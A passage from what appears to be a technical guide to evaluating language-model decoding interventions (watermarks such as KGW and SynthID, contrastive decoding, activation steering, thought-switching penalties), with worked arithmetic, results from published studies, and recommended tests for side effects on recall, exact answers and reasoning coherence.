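A low baseline may also account for some of NoWait's gains. Without a ban, QwQ-32B scored 91.3% on AMC in the NoWait study, but 98.8% and 99.2% in the two studies by the Liu teams, with traces of almost the same length. With NoWait's ban it scored 95.5%, still below the other two baselines. Wang and colleagues may have lowered their baseline by running QwQ-32B without its chat template, the standard formatting that separates the user's message from the reply. They did use the template for Qwen3-32B,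 whose baseline was a more normal 97.5%, and the ban slightly lowered that model's score.

A baseline can also be too high. Qwen3-8B scored 74.6% on AIME 2025 without a ban in the NoWait study but 68.9% in the CALM study. The model's loss under NoWait would be about nine points instead of fifteen if measured from the lower figure. Before attributing a change to a ban, an evaluator should check that the unmodified model scores about what other teams report at the same token limit.

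## Test factual recall and exact answers separately

A watermark bias is much milder than a ban on reflection words, but it acts at nearly every token, including names, dates and numbers that the model can't reword. That makes watermarks a good case for learning to test separately two abilities that benchmarks tend to mix: recalling a fact from memory, and giving an exact answer when the fact is already in the prompt.

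### How a green-list watermark works

Kirchenbauer, Geiping, Wen and colleagues proposed the best-known watermarking method, KGW, in 2023. At each step, it uses a secret key and the previous token or tokens to split the vocabulary randomly into a green list and a red list. It adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token, then picks a token as usual. Anyone with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens in a text. If half the vocabulary is green, 200 tokens of ordinary text should contain about 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of about 7, so a count of 130 is strong evidence of the watermark.

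The strength depends on δ and on γ, the share of the vocabulary that is green. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Heuristic Tuning*, derive an approximate formula for the share of green tokens in the watermarked text:

γ′ = γ·e^δ / (1 + γ(e^δ − 1))

With γ at 0.5 and δ at 2, about 88% of the tokens should be green. This estimate assumes that green tokens hold roughly a share γ of the probability at every step before δ is added to their logits. That assumption fits factual answers poorly, because a single token may hold nearly all the probability.

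### What a bias of 2 does to a fact

Suppose the correct token is red and has a probability of 0.99, and its only rival is green and has a probability of 0.01. Adding 2 to the green token's logit multiplies its weight by e², or about 7.4, so the correct token's probability falls to 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.074), or about 0.93.

Now suppose the model is less certain of the fact. The correct token has probability 0.60, a wrong rival has 0.30, and many other tokens share the remaining 0.10, half of which is on green tokens. If the rival is green and the correct token is red, the correct token falls to about 0.19 and the rival rises to 0.68.

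This is the worst of four possible splits, which are equally likely if half the vocabulary is green. The table shows the correct token's new probability for each split.

| Green tokens | Correct token at 0.99 | Correct token at 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct token only | 0.999 | 0.86 |
| Both | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Neither | 0.99 | 0.45 |
| Rival only | 0.93 | 0.19 |
| Average | 0.98 | 0.53 |

On average, sampling loses about one point on the well-known fact and seven on the half-known one. Greedy decoding widens this gap. A red token remains the top choice if it is more than 7.4 times as likely as the most likely green token, so the answer never changes for the well-known fact but changes in a quarter of cases for the half-known one. A test of famous capitals and dates could therefore show no loss.

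### Two early studies with different verdicts

The first version of *Performance Trade-offs of Watermarking Large Language Models* (Ajith, Singh and Pruthi, 2023) tested KGW on LLaMA 7B and reported little or no loss on multiple-choice questions and short answers, but a drop of 15% to 20% on translation and summaries. A later revision covered three related watermarks and more models, with δ calibrated separately for each combination, and reported losses of about 7% for multiple choice, 10% to 15% for short answers, 5% to 15% for long texts and 10% to 20% for classification.

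Watermarking probably looks harmless on multiple-choice tests because the evaluation software compares the average log-probability of each option instead of having the model write an answer. Over an option of 10 or 30 tokens, the effects of green and red tokens roughly cancel out. With a moderate KGW watermark, LLaMA 7B kept 99% of its score on HellaSwag, where it picks the best continuation of a passage, but only 86% on DROP, where it has to write a short answer about a passage.

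Classification prompts usually end with the same token, such as a colon, so a watermark based only on the previous token uses the same lists for every question. If "positive" is green and "negative" is red, the model is biased toward "positive" throughout the test. With a tenth of the vocabulary green, two labels are on different lists 18% of the time, and in that case a moderate watermark reduced accuracy on film reviews to chance. Averaging over keys mostly hid this drop.

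The translations also contained factual errors. One source sentence described a man facing 10 counts of murder, but in the watermarked German translation he had already been convicted. In another example, though, the unwatermarked model changed 2021 to 2011, so an evaluator who read only watermarked outputs would blame the watermark for some errors that the model makes without it.

None of the short-answer tasks tested recall, because the passage contained what the model needed. *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues, 2023) tested it with two sets of trivia-style questions that the model had to answer from memory. The tests used δ = 1 and greedy decoding. The table shows accuracy in percent, without and with KGW, when only the previous token determined the lists.

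| Model | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 21.7 → 19.5 | 56.9 → 55.3 | 10.3 → 11.1 |
| LLaMA 13B | 28.2 → 25.1 | 63.6 → 62.2 | 17.2 → 17.3 |
| LLaMA 30B | 33.5 → 31.6 | 70.0 → 69.0 | 35.1 → 35.6 |

When Fernandez and colleagues tested watermarking, recall fell on both question sets for all three models, and again in every run with a different number of previous tokens. The smallest model's school arithmetic scores rose about as often as they fell. Averages over six benchmarks, which also included code, fell by at most 1.4 points, and the researchers concluded that watermarking did not significantly affect performance. Some of the recall loss may come from reworded answers, since the scorer required an exact match.

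The two studies' results are closer than their conclusions suggest. A fall from 21.7% to 19.5% is only 2.2 points, but it is a tenth of the correct answers, close to the loss Ajith and colleagues found for short answers. They reported losses as a proportion of the original score, and their tasks didn't include the arithmetic that kept the other study's average from falling further. They also used stronger watermarks, with δ at about 2.1 for LLaMA 7B. In a separate test on chatbot text, Fernandez and colleagues detected only 2% of texts at δ = 1 when they allowed one false alarm in 100,000, compared with over 40% at δ = 2. The watermark found to have "no significant effect" would therefore be too weak to use at that threshold.

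Both studies suggest, on thin evidence, that stronger models lose less. The 13-billion-parameter model lost more than the 7-billion one on Natural Questions, and also on DROP in the revised study by Ajith and colleagues.

### Why perplexity misses factual errors

Fernandez and colleagues also warned that watermarks may introduce factual errors that perplexity and similarity scores don't capture well. Perplexity, the usual measure of a watermark's harm, is the exponential of the average negative log-probability a model assigns to a text's tokens, so more predictable text has lower perplexity.

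If a 200-token answer has a perplexity of 1.45 and the watermark replaces a correct year that had a probability of 0.60 with a wrong one at 0.30, the average negative log-probability per token rises by only 0.69/200, and perplexity rises to about 1.455. A harmless but unusual adjective could raise perplexity more. Similarity scores also barely reflect such an error, because two sentences that differ only in a date are nearly identical.

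*Invisible Ink, Visible Lies* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a watermarked model can regain most of its fluency and still be less accurate. The researchers gave models Wikipedia passages and asked 1,000 questions about numbers, dates, identifiers and other facts in them. The KGW watermark raised the perplexity of Llama 3.1 8B's answers from 1.45 to 12.98 and lowered accuracy by 12.9 points. The researchers then added DoLa, a form of contrastive decoding meant to reduce factual errors, and adjusted the watermark so that it was as easy to detect as before. Perplexity fell to 2.84, but accuracy was still 9.6 points below the unwatermarked score.

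### Comparing watermarks that are equally easy to detect

The same study is the best current test of exact answers. Ye and colleagues tuned each watermark until a detector caught a given share of watermarked texts while wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary ones, so a method couldn't look harmless just by being weak. They ran each question with and without the watermark and counted the answers that flipped. The table gives the net loss on Llama 3.1 8B in percentage points, which is the share of all questions that flipped from right to wrong minus the share that flipped from wrong to right.

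| Watermark | 50% detected | 90% detected | 98% detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | 2.1 | 12.9 | 22.3 |
| SWEET | 2.3 | 15.0 | 23.1 |
| GumbelSoft | 2.0 | 8.3 | 18.2 |
| DiPmark | 0.7 | 6.8 | 8.7 |
| Gumbel-Max | 0.6 | 3.7 | 5.5 |
| SynthID-style | 0.5 | 2.7 | 4.8 |

Results on Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B were similar. With KGW, numbers and dates suffered most.

To find the source of the damage, Ye and colleagues removed the bias from tokens that matched facts in the passage and left it on all others. At 90% detection, the KGW loss fell from 12.9 points to 2.4, so most of the harm came directly from the bias on the answer tokens. The rest came indirectly, from earlier changes in the text. When they also strengthened the model's attention to the relevant part of the passage, the loss fell to 0.9 points. The indirect harm grew with output length and exceeded the direct harm after about 70 tokens.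 An evaluator should therefore ask for the same fact early and late in a response, since a test with one-line answers would miss the delayed effect.

This repair works only if the facts are in the prompt, where the software can find the tokens to exempt. It can't protect recall in the same way, because nobody has a list of the right answers in advance.

### Reasoning models and the conflict over SynthID

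KGW appears far less harmful in *Distilling the Thought, Watermarking the Answer* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026). They propose ReasonMark, which watermarks the final response but not the reasoning trace, and compare it with 12 other watermarks on two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models. The table shows some of the results for Qwen3-32B. Perplexity is for continuations of web text, and a detection score of 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

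| Watermark | Perplexity | AIME accuracy | AIME detection | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.55 | 70.0% | – | 94.0% |
| ReasonMark | 10.31 | 69.9% | 99.95 | 94.0% |
| EWD | 11.89 | 69.5% | 99.91 | 93.7% |
| KGW | 12.15 | 69.2% | 98.16 | 93.0% |
| SWEET | 12.46 | 66.0% | 99.86 | 93.7% |
| Unigram | 10.66 | 56.0% | 93.27 | 93.9% |
| SynthID | 12.69 | 52.3% | 83.12 | 90.5% |

Across the 12 competing methods, losses ranged from 0.1 to 3.5 points on GSM8K and from 0.5 to 17.7 points on AIME. Unigram, which uses one fixed green list, lost 0.1 points on GSM8K, and its perplexity was almost the same as with no watermark. An evaluator with only those two results would have picked it over KGW, even though Unigram lost 14 points on AIME and KGW lost less than one.

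KGW's small loss here is compatible with the 12.9-point loss in the study by Ye and colleagues, which seems to have used a far stronger bias. KGW raised perplexity by 15% at δ = 2 in the ReasonMark experiments, but multiplied it by nine in the other study. The stronger bias may have been needed because short answers give a detector few tokens to count. The two studies used different texts, so the comparison is rough. Mathematical traces also leave the model room to correct a wrong digit, unlike one-line answers.

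ReasonMark watermarks only the final response, and a reasoning model has usually reached its answer before that begins. Any watermark that starts there should therefore do little harm to accuracy, which makes ReasonMark's own result less surprising. To judge the rest of the method, one would have to compare it with KGW confined to the final response as well.

The SynthID results are harder to reconcile. SynthID reduced performance the least of six methods in one study and the most of 12 in the other, where it was also the hardest to detect. Unlike KGW, SynthID and Gumbel-Max leave the token probabilities unchanged and use the key in place of the random number generator that picks a token. They therefore change sampling rather than the logits, but the same tests apply. Averaged over many keys, each token should come up as often as it would without the watermark, so a loss of 18 points is hard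 to explain by what happens at a single step. The settings Liu and colleagues used may be responsible, or something may go wrong specifically in long traces.

The answer matters because this kind of watermark is now in commercial use. Anthropic announced a version of SynthID for future Claude models, to comply with the EU AI Act, in *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026). OpenAI extended its own marking to text in the EU in October (*Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem*, 2026). Its method, textGrain, combines green and red lists with a draw that follows the model's probabilities, according to *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026).

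Anthropic argues that its watermark doesn't affect the answer when only one word is right, as in the title of Newton's *Principia Mathematica*. That is true of facts the model knows well. But when the model gives two dates similar probabilities, the watermark key determines which one it writes. On average, this should cause no more errors than ordinary sampling, but the evidence Anthropic cites doesn't test that. It consists of user ratings of Gemini, side-by-side judgments by human raters, and internal checks of content, creativity and readability. A user may rate a fluent answer highly without knowing that the year is wrong.

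### Why the same bias costs models different amounts

Deng, Seif and Xie (2026), in *Watermarkability*, explain why a value of δ that is safe on one model may not be safe on another. What matters is M, the probability that the unmodified model already gives to the favored tokens as a group. To raise that probability to a target τ, the software has to add

δ = ln(τ / (1 − τ)) − ln(M / (1 − M))

and the smallest possible KL divergence from the original distribution is

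τ · ln(τ / M) + (1 − τ) · ln((1 − τ) / (1 − M))

Raising a favored group of tokens to a total probability of 0.99 takes a logit bias of 4.6 if the group starts at 0.5, and the new distribution has a KL divergence of 0.64 nats from the original. If the group starts at 0.01, the required bias is 9.2 and the divergence is 4.5 nats.

The cost therefore depends on how M varies from step to step, as well as on its average. If the favored group has 50% of the probability at every step, the average cost is 0.64 nats. If it has 99% at half the steps and 1% at the others, the average probability is still 50%, but the average cost is 2.25 nats. A confident model is closer to the second case because most of its probability is on one token, which is either in the group or not.

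Deng and colleagues tested this with six rules for choosing the favored group and a bias of 20, which nearly bans the other tokens. Perplexity rose to between 3.6 and 13.2 times its normal value on Qwen3-8B, but to at most 3.7 times on the much weaker OPT-125M. Over the 12 combinations of model and rule, the estimate computed in advance correlated strongly with the rise in log-perplexity (r = 0.93). They didn't measure task accuracy, so the estimate is useful for predicting distortion but can't replace a recall test.

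The strength of the bias probably explains why this seems to contradict the suggestion that stronger models lose less. A model's confident choices survive a bias of 1 or 2, but a bias of 20 overturns nearly every choice outside the favored group, so the model has to write tokens it had given a very low probability.

### A recall test grouped by confidence

A good recall test has open-ended questions with short answers that a scorer can check, such as names, years and quantities. The evaluator should run every question twice, once from memory and once with a passage that contains the answer. If accuracy falls only in the runs from memory, the watermark is hurting recall. If it falls in both, the model is failing to write exact tokens even when they are in the prompt.

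Before turning the watermark on, the evaluator asks the unmodified model each question about 20 times and records how often its most common answer comes up. This share is a simple measure of confidence that, unlike token probabilities, is available on hosted models. Sorting the questions by this share into three or four groups is enough, for example above 95%, 70% to 95%, 40% to 70%, and below 40%. The baseline accuracy for each group has to come from fresh runs, because some questions enter the top group by luck and their scores will drop a little on the next run even without the watermark.

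A small drop in the overall score can hide a larger one on questions where the model is uncertain. Suppose a test has 900 questions on which the model's top answer has a probability of 0.99, and 100 on which the top answer has 0.60 and the runner-up 0.30. Assume that these probabilities match how often the answers are right, that each answer is a single token, and that decoding is greedy with δ = 2 and half the vocabulary green. None of the 900 answers change. Of the 100 uncertain ones, 25 change: about 15 go from right to wrong, 7 or 8 from wrong to right, and the rest from one wrong answer to another. Accuracy in the uncertain group falls from 60% to about 52%, while the score for the whole test falls by less than one point. Reporting changes in both directions is also useful, because the net loss of 7 or 8 correct answers understates how many answers changed.

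The prompt should allow the model to say that it doesn't know, and the scorer should count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately. An eight-point drop in accuracy is fairly harmless if the lost right answers become abstentions, but much worse if they become wrong answers. The bias can also make a model guess when it would have abstained, because guesses and abstentions begin with different tokens. If 10 abstentions in 100 questions become guesses and three of them are right, accuracy rises by three points even though the model also gives seven more wrong answers.

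The evaluator should repeat the test with several keys and report the spread. Recall prompts often end with the same token, as classification prompts do, so with a single key the same green list may apply to the first token of every answer. A watermark that works through sampling needs a baseline with ordinary sampling at the same temperature. Fernandez and colleagues found almost no loss from a watermark of this type, but its scores were nearly identical to those from greedy decoding, including 12.80% on HumanEval in all seven runs of the smallest model. Random draws would have varied more, so the test probably gave the watermark few chances to change the output.

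## Check the abilities that steering was not aimed at

Watermarks reduce recall because their bias ignores what the tokens mean. A steering bias instead favors tokens that a second model rates unusually high or low, to give the output more of some quality. Researchers who steer a model toward better reasoning test its reasoning, but any losses are likely to be in abilities they had no reason to test.

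### Subtracting a weaker model

Contrastive decoding steers by subtraction. It runs a large model, the expert, alongside a much smaller one, the amateur, and favors tokens that the expert rates higher than the amateur does. Dull or repetitive continuations tend to rank high under both models, so the subtraction makes them less likely. O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied it to reasoning with this formula:

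z′ = (1 + β)·z_expert − β·z_amateur if p_expert ≥ α·p_max, otherwise −∞

Here p_max is the expert's probability for its top token, β is the steering strength, and α is a plausibility cut-off. (In the earlier formula for steering with a second model, α was the strength.) O'Brien and Lewis mostly set β to 0.5 and α to 0.1, a cut-off that masks every token less than a tenth as likely as the expert's top token.

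In terms of probabilities, each surviving token gets a weight of p_expert · (p_expert / p_amateur)^β. The table applies this formula to an invented factual question.

| Token | Expert's probability | Amateur's probability | Weight at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Wrong answer | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| Irrelevant word | 0.02 | 0.00001 | 0.89 |

Without the cut-off, the irrelevant word would score highest because the amateur model gives it almost no probability. The cut-off removes it, since 0.02 is less than a tenth of 0.55. But the wrong answer still scores higher than the correct one, because the amateur also gives the correct answer a high probability, which the subtraction penalizes.

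### Better logic, worse arithmetic and recall

O'Brien and Lewis tested LLaMA models of 7 to 65 billion parameters, with a 1.5-billion-parameter amateur model. Current models are far more capable, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, but their study is still a good example because they checked for losses outside the target ability.

On GSM8K, contrastive decoding raised the largest model's accuracy from 51.0% to 56.8%. The researchers classified the errors on 100 questions by hand. Missing steps fell from 22 to 20 and misunderstandings from 24 to 21, but arithmetic errors rose from 4 to 8. Four extra errors could easily be due to chance, so they also tested bare multiplication and subtraction problems, where accuracy fell at all four model sizes, but only by 0.1 to 0.8 points.

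In tests of factual recall without written reasoning, contrastive decoding lowered accuracy from 60.0% to 57.8% on OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice test, and from 72.2% to 69.9% on TriviaQA. The TriviaQA scorer was too strict. Of 100 rejected answers from each condition, 49 were right without contrastive decoding and 46 with it. Correcting for this raises the two scores to about 85.8% and 83.7%, so the gap hardly changes.

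Contrastive decoding also made the model copy less from the question. O'Brien and Lewis suggest this may be related to the better reasoning, because repeating the question adds no information. Copying less could hurt tasks that depend on it, such as quoting a contract or reusing a variable name, but O'Brien and Lewis didn't test any.

The results also depended on the steering strength, β, and the choice of amateur. At β = 1, GSM8K accuracy rose by about seven points on the 30-billion-parameter model and fell by about six on the 65-billion-parameter model. At β = 0.5, a fully trained 7-billion-parameter amateur lowered the 65-billion-parameter model's score to 49.9%, while an early training checkpoint of the same amateur raised it to 57.0%. A study's description of its intervention is therefore incomplete unless it identifies the exact amateur, including the training checkpoint.

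### Newer methods, tested only on reasoning

Zhang and colleagues used ThinkLogit to steer Qwen2.5-32B into long reasoning. The method adds what a small model gained from training instead of subtracting what a small model has already learned. It improved mathematics scores and also raised accuracy from 36.9% to 41.8% on GPQA and from 48.3% to 54.1% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. All six benchmarks test reasoning, and there was no separate recall test. GPQA also requires scientific knowledge, but better reasoning could raise that score even if recall got slightly worse.

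One of their experiments shows how an improvement in one area can fail to carry over to another. They trained the small reasoning model further on mathematics problems to make it a better guide. With the new guide, accuracy on the hardest MATH-500 problems rose from 55.3% to 58.5%, but the LiveCodeBench score fell from 54.1% to 52.4%. That drop is small enough to be noise, but if they had run only mathematics tests, nobody would have known to check whether coding had got worse.

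*Thinking by Subtraction* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) applies contrastive decoding only when the model's confidence is low compared with recent steps. The method needs no second model. It keeps a copy of the text in which placeholders replace the tokens the model wrote most confidently. At low-confidence steps, it computes logits from this copy and subtracts them from the normal logits.

Accuracy rose by 1.7 to 5.0 points in all 12 combinations of three Qwen3 models (4 to 14 billion parameters) and four mathematics competitions. The AIME 2025 gains are probably slightly overstated, because the main results use the best of four threshold settings for each model. All the tests were in mathematics, and Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the method's effect on more general tasks is still unknown.

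Steering only at uncertain steps should protect facts the model knows well, but it doesn't protect half-known facts, where confidence is low. The recall test grouped by confidence would therefore suit this method especially well.

### A comparison from inside the model

Researchers have tested unrelated abilities more thoroughly for activation steering, which adds a learned vector to the model's internal states, than for logit rules. Their methods work for both kinds of steering, but the size of activation steering's side effects is weak evidence about logit rules because the interventions are different.

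Braun (2025) notes in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that steering vectors often work on average but have the opposite effect on some inputs, and that strong steering can degrade the text. The average effect can therefore be misleading even for the behavior that steering targets.

*Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) compares putting a request such as "be funny" in the prompt with using Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire that turns the request into changes to selected internal features. Two Llama models answered 171 MMLU questions with step-by-step reasoning under 14 such requests. GPT-4o-mini rated each response from 1 to 5 for coherence and for how well it showed the requested behavior.

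| Model and measure | No request | Prompt | Feature steering | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, accuracy | 64.1% | 66.2% | 46.3% | 52.9% |
| Llama 8B, coherence | 4.6 | 4.6 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Llama 8B, requested behavior | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| Llama 70B, accuracy | 85.5% | 86.9% | 73.4% | 79.0% |
| Llama 70B, coherence | 4.9 | 4.9 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| Llama 70B, requested behavior | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 3.3 |

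Compared with the prompt, feature steering lowered the smaller model's accuracy by about 20 points and the larger model's by 13.5. These are averages, and the worst losses were larger. Steering the 8B model to be persuasive left its accuracy at 61.4%, but steering it to be educational and accessible reduced accuracy to 24.7%, about what guessing among four options would give. Some of the loss may be a formatting problem, because a response without the required answer tag counted as wrong.

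The comparison is somewhat unfair to steering, though. The prompt barely changed the larger model's behavior, and an intervention that does almost nothing will have few side effects. Sprejer and colleagues also tested only the tool's default strength, and a weaker setting might have kept most of the behavior with a much smaller loss of accuracy. On the 8B model, however, combining the prompt with steering produced more of the requested behavior and better accuracy than steering alone, so steering alone was a poor choice at that strength.

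Coherence ratings were also a weak substitute for checking answers. Their correlation with accuracy on individual responses was only about 0.3.

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) found much less damage to reasoning. They applied five activation-steering methods to three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters to change refusals, hallucination or bias, then measured the other behaviors across 18 datasets. Reasoning scores typically moved by about one point.

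Two features of the study probably explain much of the difference. In its standard setting, the study kept steering mild by rejecting any vector that changed the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary instructions by more than 0.1 nats of KL divergence. The models also had to answer the reasoning questions with a single token and no reasoning trace. The result is reassuring about short answers under mild steering, but the study did not test whether steering disrupts a long chain of steps.

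### Adding up side effects without hiding losses

Suppose a steering method changes four unrelated abilities by these amounts:

| Ability | Change in points |
|---|---|
| Recall from memory | −8 |
| Code | +5 |
| Reading comprehension | +2 |
| Translation | +1 |

The average change is zero, so a reader who saw only the average might conclude that the steering had no side effects. But users would get eight fewer right answers per hundred factual questions.

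Squaring the changes before averaging them stops gains and losses from canceling, but it also makes an improvement look the same as damage. Siu and colleagues solve this by keeping two totals. Let Δ_i be the change in ability i, with the sign set so that a negative number always means harm, and let n be the number of abilities:

Harm² = (1/n) · Σ min(Δ_i, 0)²

Benefit² = (1/n) · Σ max(Δ_i, 0)²

In the example, Harm² is 64/4, or 16, and Benefit² is (25 + 4 + 1)/4, or 7.5. Taking square roots gives 4.0 points of harm and 2.7 points of benefit. The single loss makes up 68% of the squared total (16 of 23.5), even though the other three abilities improved.

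Siu and colleagues applied this to 990 measured side effects, of which 515 (52%) were harmful, 343 were beneficial and 132 were zero. Harmful changes made up 84.3% of the total squared deviation. This share is higher than 52% because the harmful changes were larger on average, and squaring gives large changes extra weight.

Separating harmful changes from improvements can also prevent readers from mistaking an improvement for damage. When the researchers steered models to stop refusing harmful requests, scores for honesty and factual accuracy moved by 6.6 points, but only 30% of the squared change was harmful, so these scores mostly improved. For social behaviors such as flattering the user, 99% of the squared change was harmful.

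O'Brien and Lewis's results include a less dramatic example of a hidden loss. At β = 1, the 65-billion-parameter model's mean score on eight multiple-choice tests rose from 72.4% to 73.1%. (The paper prints a higher mean, which doesn't match the individual scores.) Gains of almost four points on two tests outweighed a 2.2-point loss on ARC-Easy, a set of simple science questions.

Random error can't cancel out of these totals either. If steering has no effect but each measured change has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, Harm will still be about 1.4. An evaluator who samples responses can measure this floor by running the unmodified model twice and calculating Harm between the two runs.

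### Choosing the abilities and the baseline

The evaluator should fix the list of abilities before seeing any results, along with the test for each one and which direction counts as harm. Otherwise it is too easy to drop an awkward test or to decide afterwards that a change was intended. The list should include abilities that the formula puts at risk and a few that seem safe, because predictions can be wrong. For a method meant to improve reasoning, it could look like this:

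| Ability | Test | Reason to include it |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Short factual answers from memory | Contrastive decoding lowered it |
| Copying | Exact answers from a supplied passage | Contrastive decoding reduced copying |
| Arithmetic | Bare calculations | Word problems can hide calculation errors |
| Code | Programs that must pass tests | A guide trained on mathematics may not help |
| Format | Share of valid JSON | Steering may displace required symbols |
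| Social behavior | Prompts that invite flattery or false agreement | Activation steering changed it most |

The report should then list the change in each ability, the mean change, and which ability had the worst loss. That loss needs to be measured again on new questions, because the lowest of several noisy scores exaggerates the harm. The score of the best of several penalty strengths exaggerates the gain for the same reason.

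A prompt with the same goal also belongs in the comparison, because it takes the least effort to try and works on hosted models that don't expose their logits. To make the comparison fair, the evaluator can try several prompts and steering strengths, then compare the side effects of a prompt and a steering strength that improve the target ability by the same amount.

Prompting won't always match the gain from steering. When Zhang and colleagues put one example of long reasoning in the prompt, the responses became longer but less accurate. In a case like that, the evaluator can't compare the two methods at equal gain, and should report the best result from any prompt alongside steering's gain and its worst loss.

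## Read the reasoning as well as the answer

A model can earn the same benchmark score in two runs with very different reasoning. It may work through each problem in one run, but drop sound approaches halfway in the other and sometimes guess right. Scoring only final answers doesn't reveal this difference, which matters to anyone who relies on the reasoning, such as a student following a proof.

Coherence is easier to measure as three narrower properties. The model should carry each line of thought through to a result or give a reason for abandoning it. No step should contradict an earlier one that the model hasn't withdrawn. The final answer should also follow from the trace, so if the trace ends with x = 12, the answer shouldn't be 13.

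### A penalty for changing approach

One logit rule targets the first of these properties, and its inventors measured the reasoning as well as the score. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, argued that reasoning models often abandon a promising approach too early, which they called underthinking. They divided each response into "thoughts", stretches of reasoning that follow one approach, and penalized words such as "alternatively" that tend to start a new one. Their thought-switching penalty changes the logit z of a token at position t:

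z′ = z − α if the token is a switching word and t < Ψ + β, otherwise z′ = z

Here Ψ is the position where the current thought began, α is the strength of the penalty, and β is its duration in tokens. With α at 3 and β at 600, the odds of a switching word fall by a factor of 20 for the first 600 tokens of each thought and then return to normal. The model can still switch during the penalty, since a switching word with a probability of 90% only falls to about 31%.

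To choose the settings, the team ran QwQ-32B-Preview on 60 problems from AIME 2022 and 2023. The table gives the accuracy in percent.

| Strength α | β = 300 | β = 400 | β = 500 | β = 600 | β = 700 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 35.2 | 39.3 | 38.5 | 39.8 | 37.1 |
| 5 | 37.0 | 37.1 | 38.7 | 39.4 | 39.4 |
| 10 | 39.0 | 37.1 | 39.1 | 38.0 | 39.0 |
| 20 | 39.4 | 38.4 | 39.2 | 38.0 | 38.3 |

They picked the setting with the highest score, α = 3 and β = 600. But 19 of the 20 settings scored between 37.0% and 39.8% with no clear trend, which means many others might do equally well. The sweep also has no row for a penalty of zero, so it doesn't show whether any setting helped on these problems.

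They then kept those settings for other tests, which avoids the bias of reporting the best of several scores. The last two columns give the average number of switching words per response.

| Model and test | Accuracy, no penalty | Accuracy, penalty | Switching words, no penalty | Switching words, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview, AIME 2024 | 38.3% | 44.1% | 16.1 | 13.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, GPQA | 57.6% | 59.1% | 21.1 | 7.3 |
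| QwQ-32B-Preview, hardest MATH-500 problems | 83.1% | 83.7% | 12.6 | 5.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, AIME 2024 | 61.4% | 64.1% | 8.2 | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2024 | 73.8% | 74.8% | 13.8 | 5.7 |

Accuracy rose every time, but the gains don't match the reductions in switching. The largest gain, 5.8 points, came where switching words fell by only 14%. On GPQA, switching words fell by two thirds and accuracy rose by 1.5 points. The penalty may well help, but these figures are weak evidence that it helps by making the model complete each line of reasoning.

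Later tests found smaller and less consistent effects. *SteadyThought* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the penalty on four models. AIME 2024 accuracy rose by 0.4 to 2.9 points on three of them and fell from 62.1% to 58.3% on Qwen3-8B. In *SmartSwitch* (2025), accuracy on the same exam rose from 28.9% to 31.3%. Both teams were proposing competing methods, so they had little reason to look for the penalty's best settings.

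Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CyclicReflex*, report that the penalty helped R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on hard MATH-500 problems and hurt it on easy and medium ones. On a problem about seating people in a circle, the unpenalized model wrote "Wait, no", reconsidered, and reached the right answer. With the penalty, it didn't make that correction and got the problem wrong. The pattern across difficulty levels could be partly luck, though, because the researchers sorted problems by how long the model's responses were and how many reflection words they contained, apparently using the unpenalized run. A problem can be grouped as hard because of one unlucky, rambling response, and a second attempt will then tend to go better even without a penalty. Sorting a second unpenalized run into the same groups would show how much of the pattern is due to luck.

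### The underthinking score

To measure abandoned ideas directly, Wang, Liu and colleagues looked for the first thought in each wrong response that could have led to the right answer. Suppose there are N wrong responses. Let T_i be the number of tokens in response i, and C_i the number up to the end of its first correct thought. The underthinking score is

(1/N) · Σ (1 − C_i / T_i)

In the paper's example, QwQ-32B-Preview went through 25 thoughts in 7,681 tokens and ended with a guess. The first thought, which ended at token 411, already contained a workable approach. The score for this response is 1 − 411/7,681, or 0.946, so about 95% of the tokens came after that thought.

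A response with no correct thought gets an underthinking score of 0, the best possible value, because C_i is then set equal to T_i. An intervention that stops a model from producing correct thoughts would therefore improve its score. A more accurate model can also score worse. On the hardest MATH-500 problems, DeepSeek-R1 had an accuracy of 92.5% and an underthinking score of 65.4 out of 100, while QwQ-32B-Preview had 84.3% and 58.2.

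The paper's main results use a weighted underthinking score that averages over all responses and counts right ones as 0, so higher accuracy lowers the score even if the wrong responses are no better. On AIME 2024, the penalty lowered QwQ-32B-Preview's weighted score from 40.6 to 35.8, but about four fifths of that drop came from having fewer wrong answers. Dividing by the share of wrong responses gives the average score for those responses alone, which was 65.8 without the penalty and 64.0 with it, so they contained almost as much underthinking as before. Evaluators should report accuracy and the quality of the wrong responses separately.

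### What judge errors do to small differences

The score also depends on an automatic judge. Two distilled models read each thought along with the correct answer and rated how confident they were that the thought could lead to that answer. A thought counted as correct if either model gave the top rating. In a test on the final thoughts of 90 responses, the judge correctly classified 29 of the 35 correct thoughts (82.9%) and 45 of the 55 incorrect ones (81.8%). With only 35 correct thoughts in the test, the judge's true accuracy on correct thoughts could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 92%.

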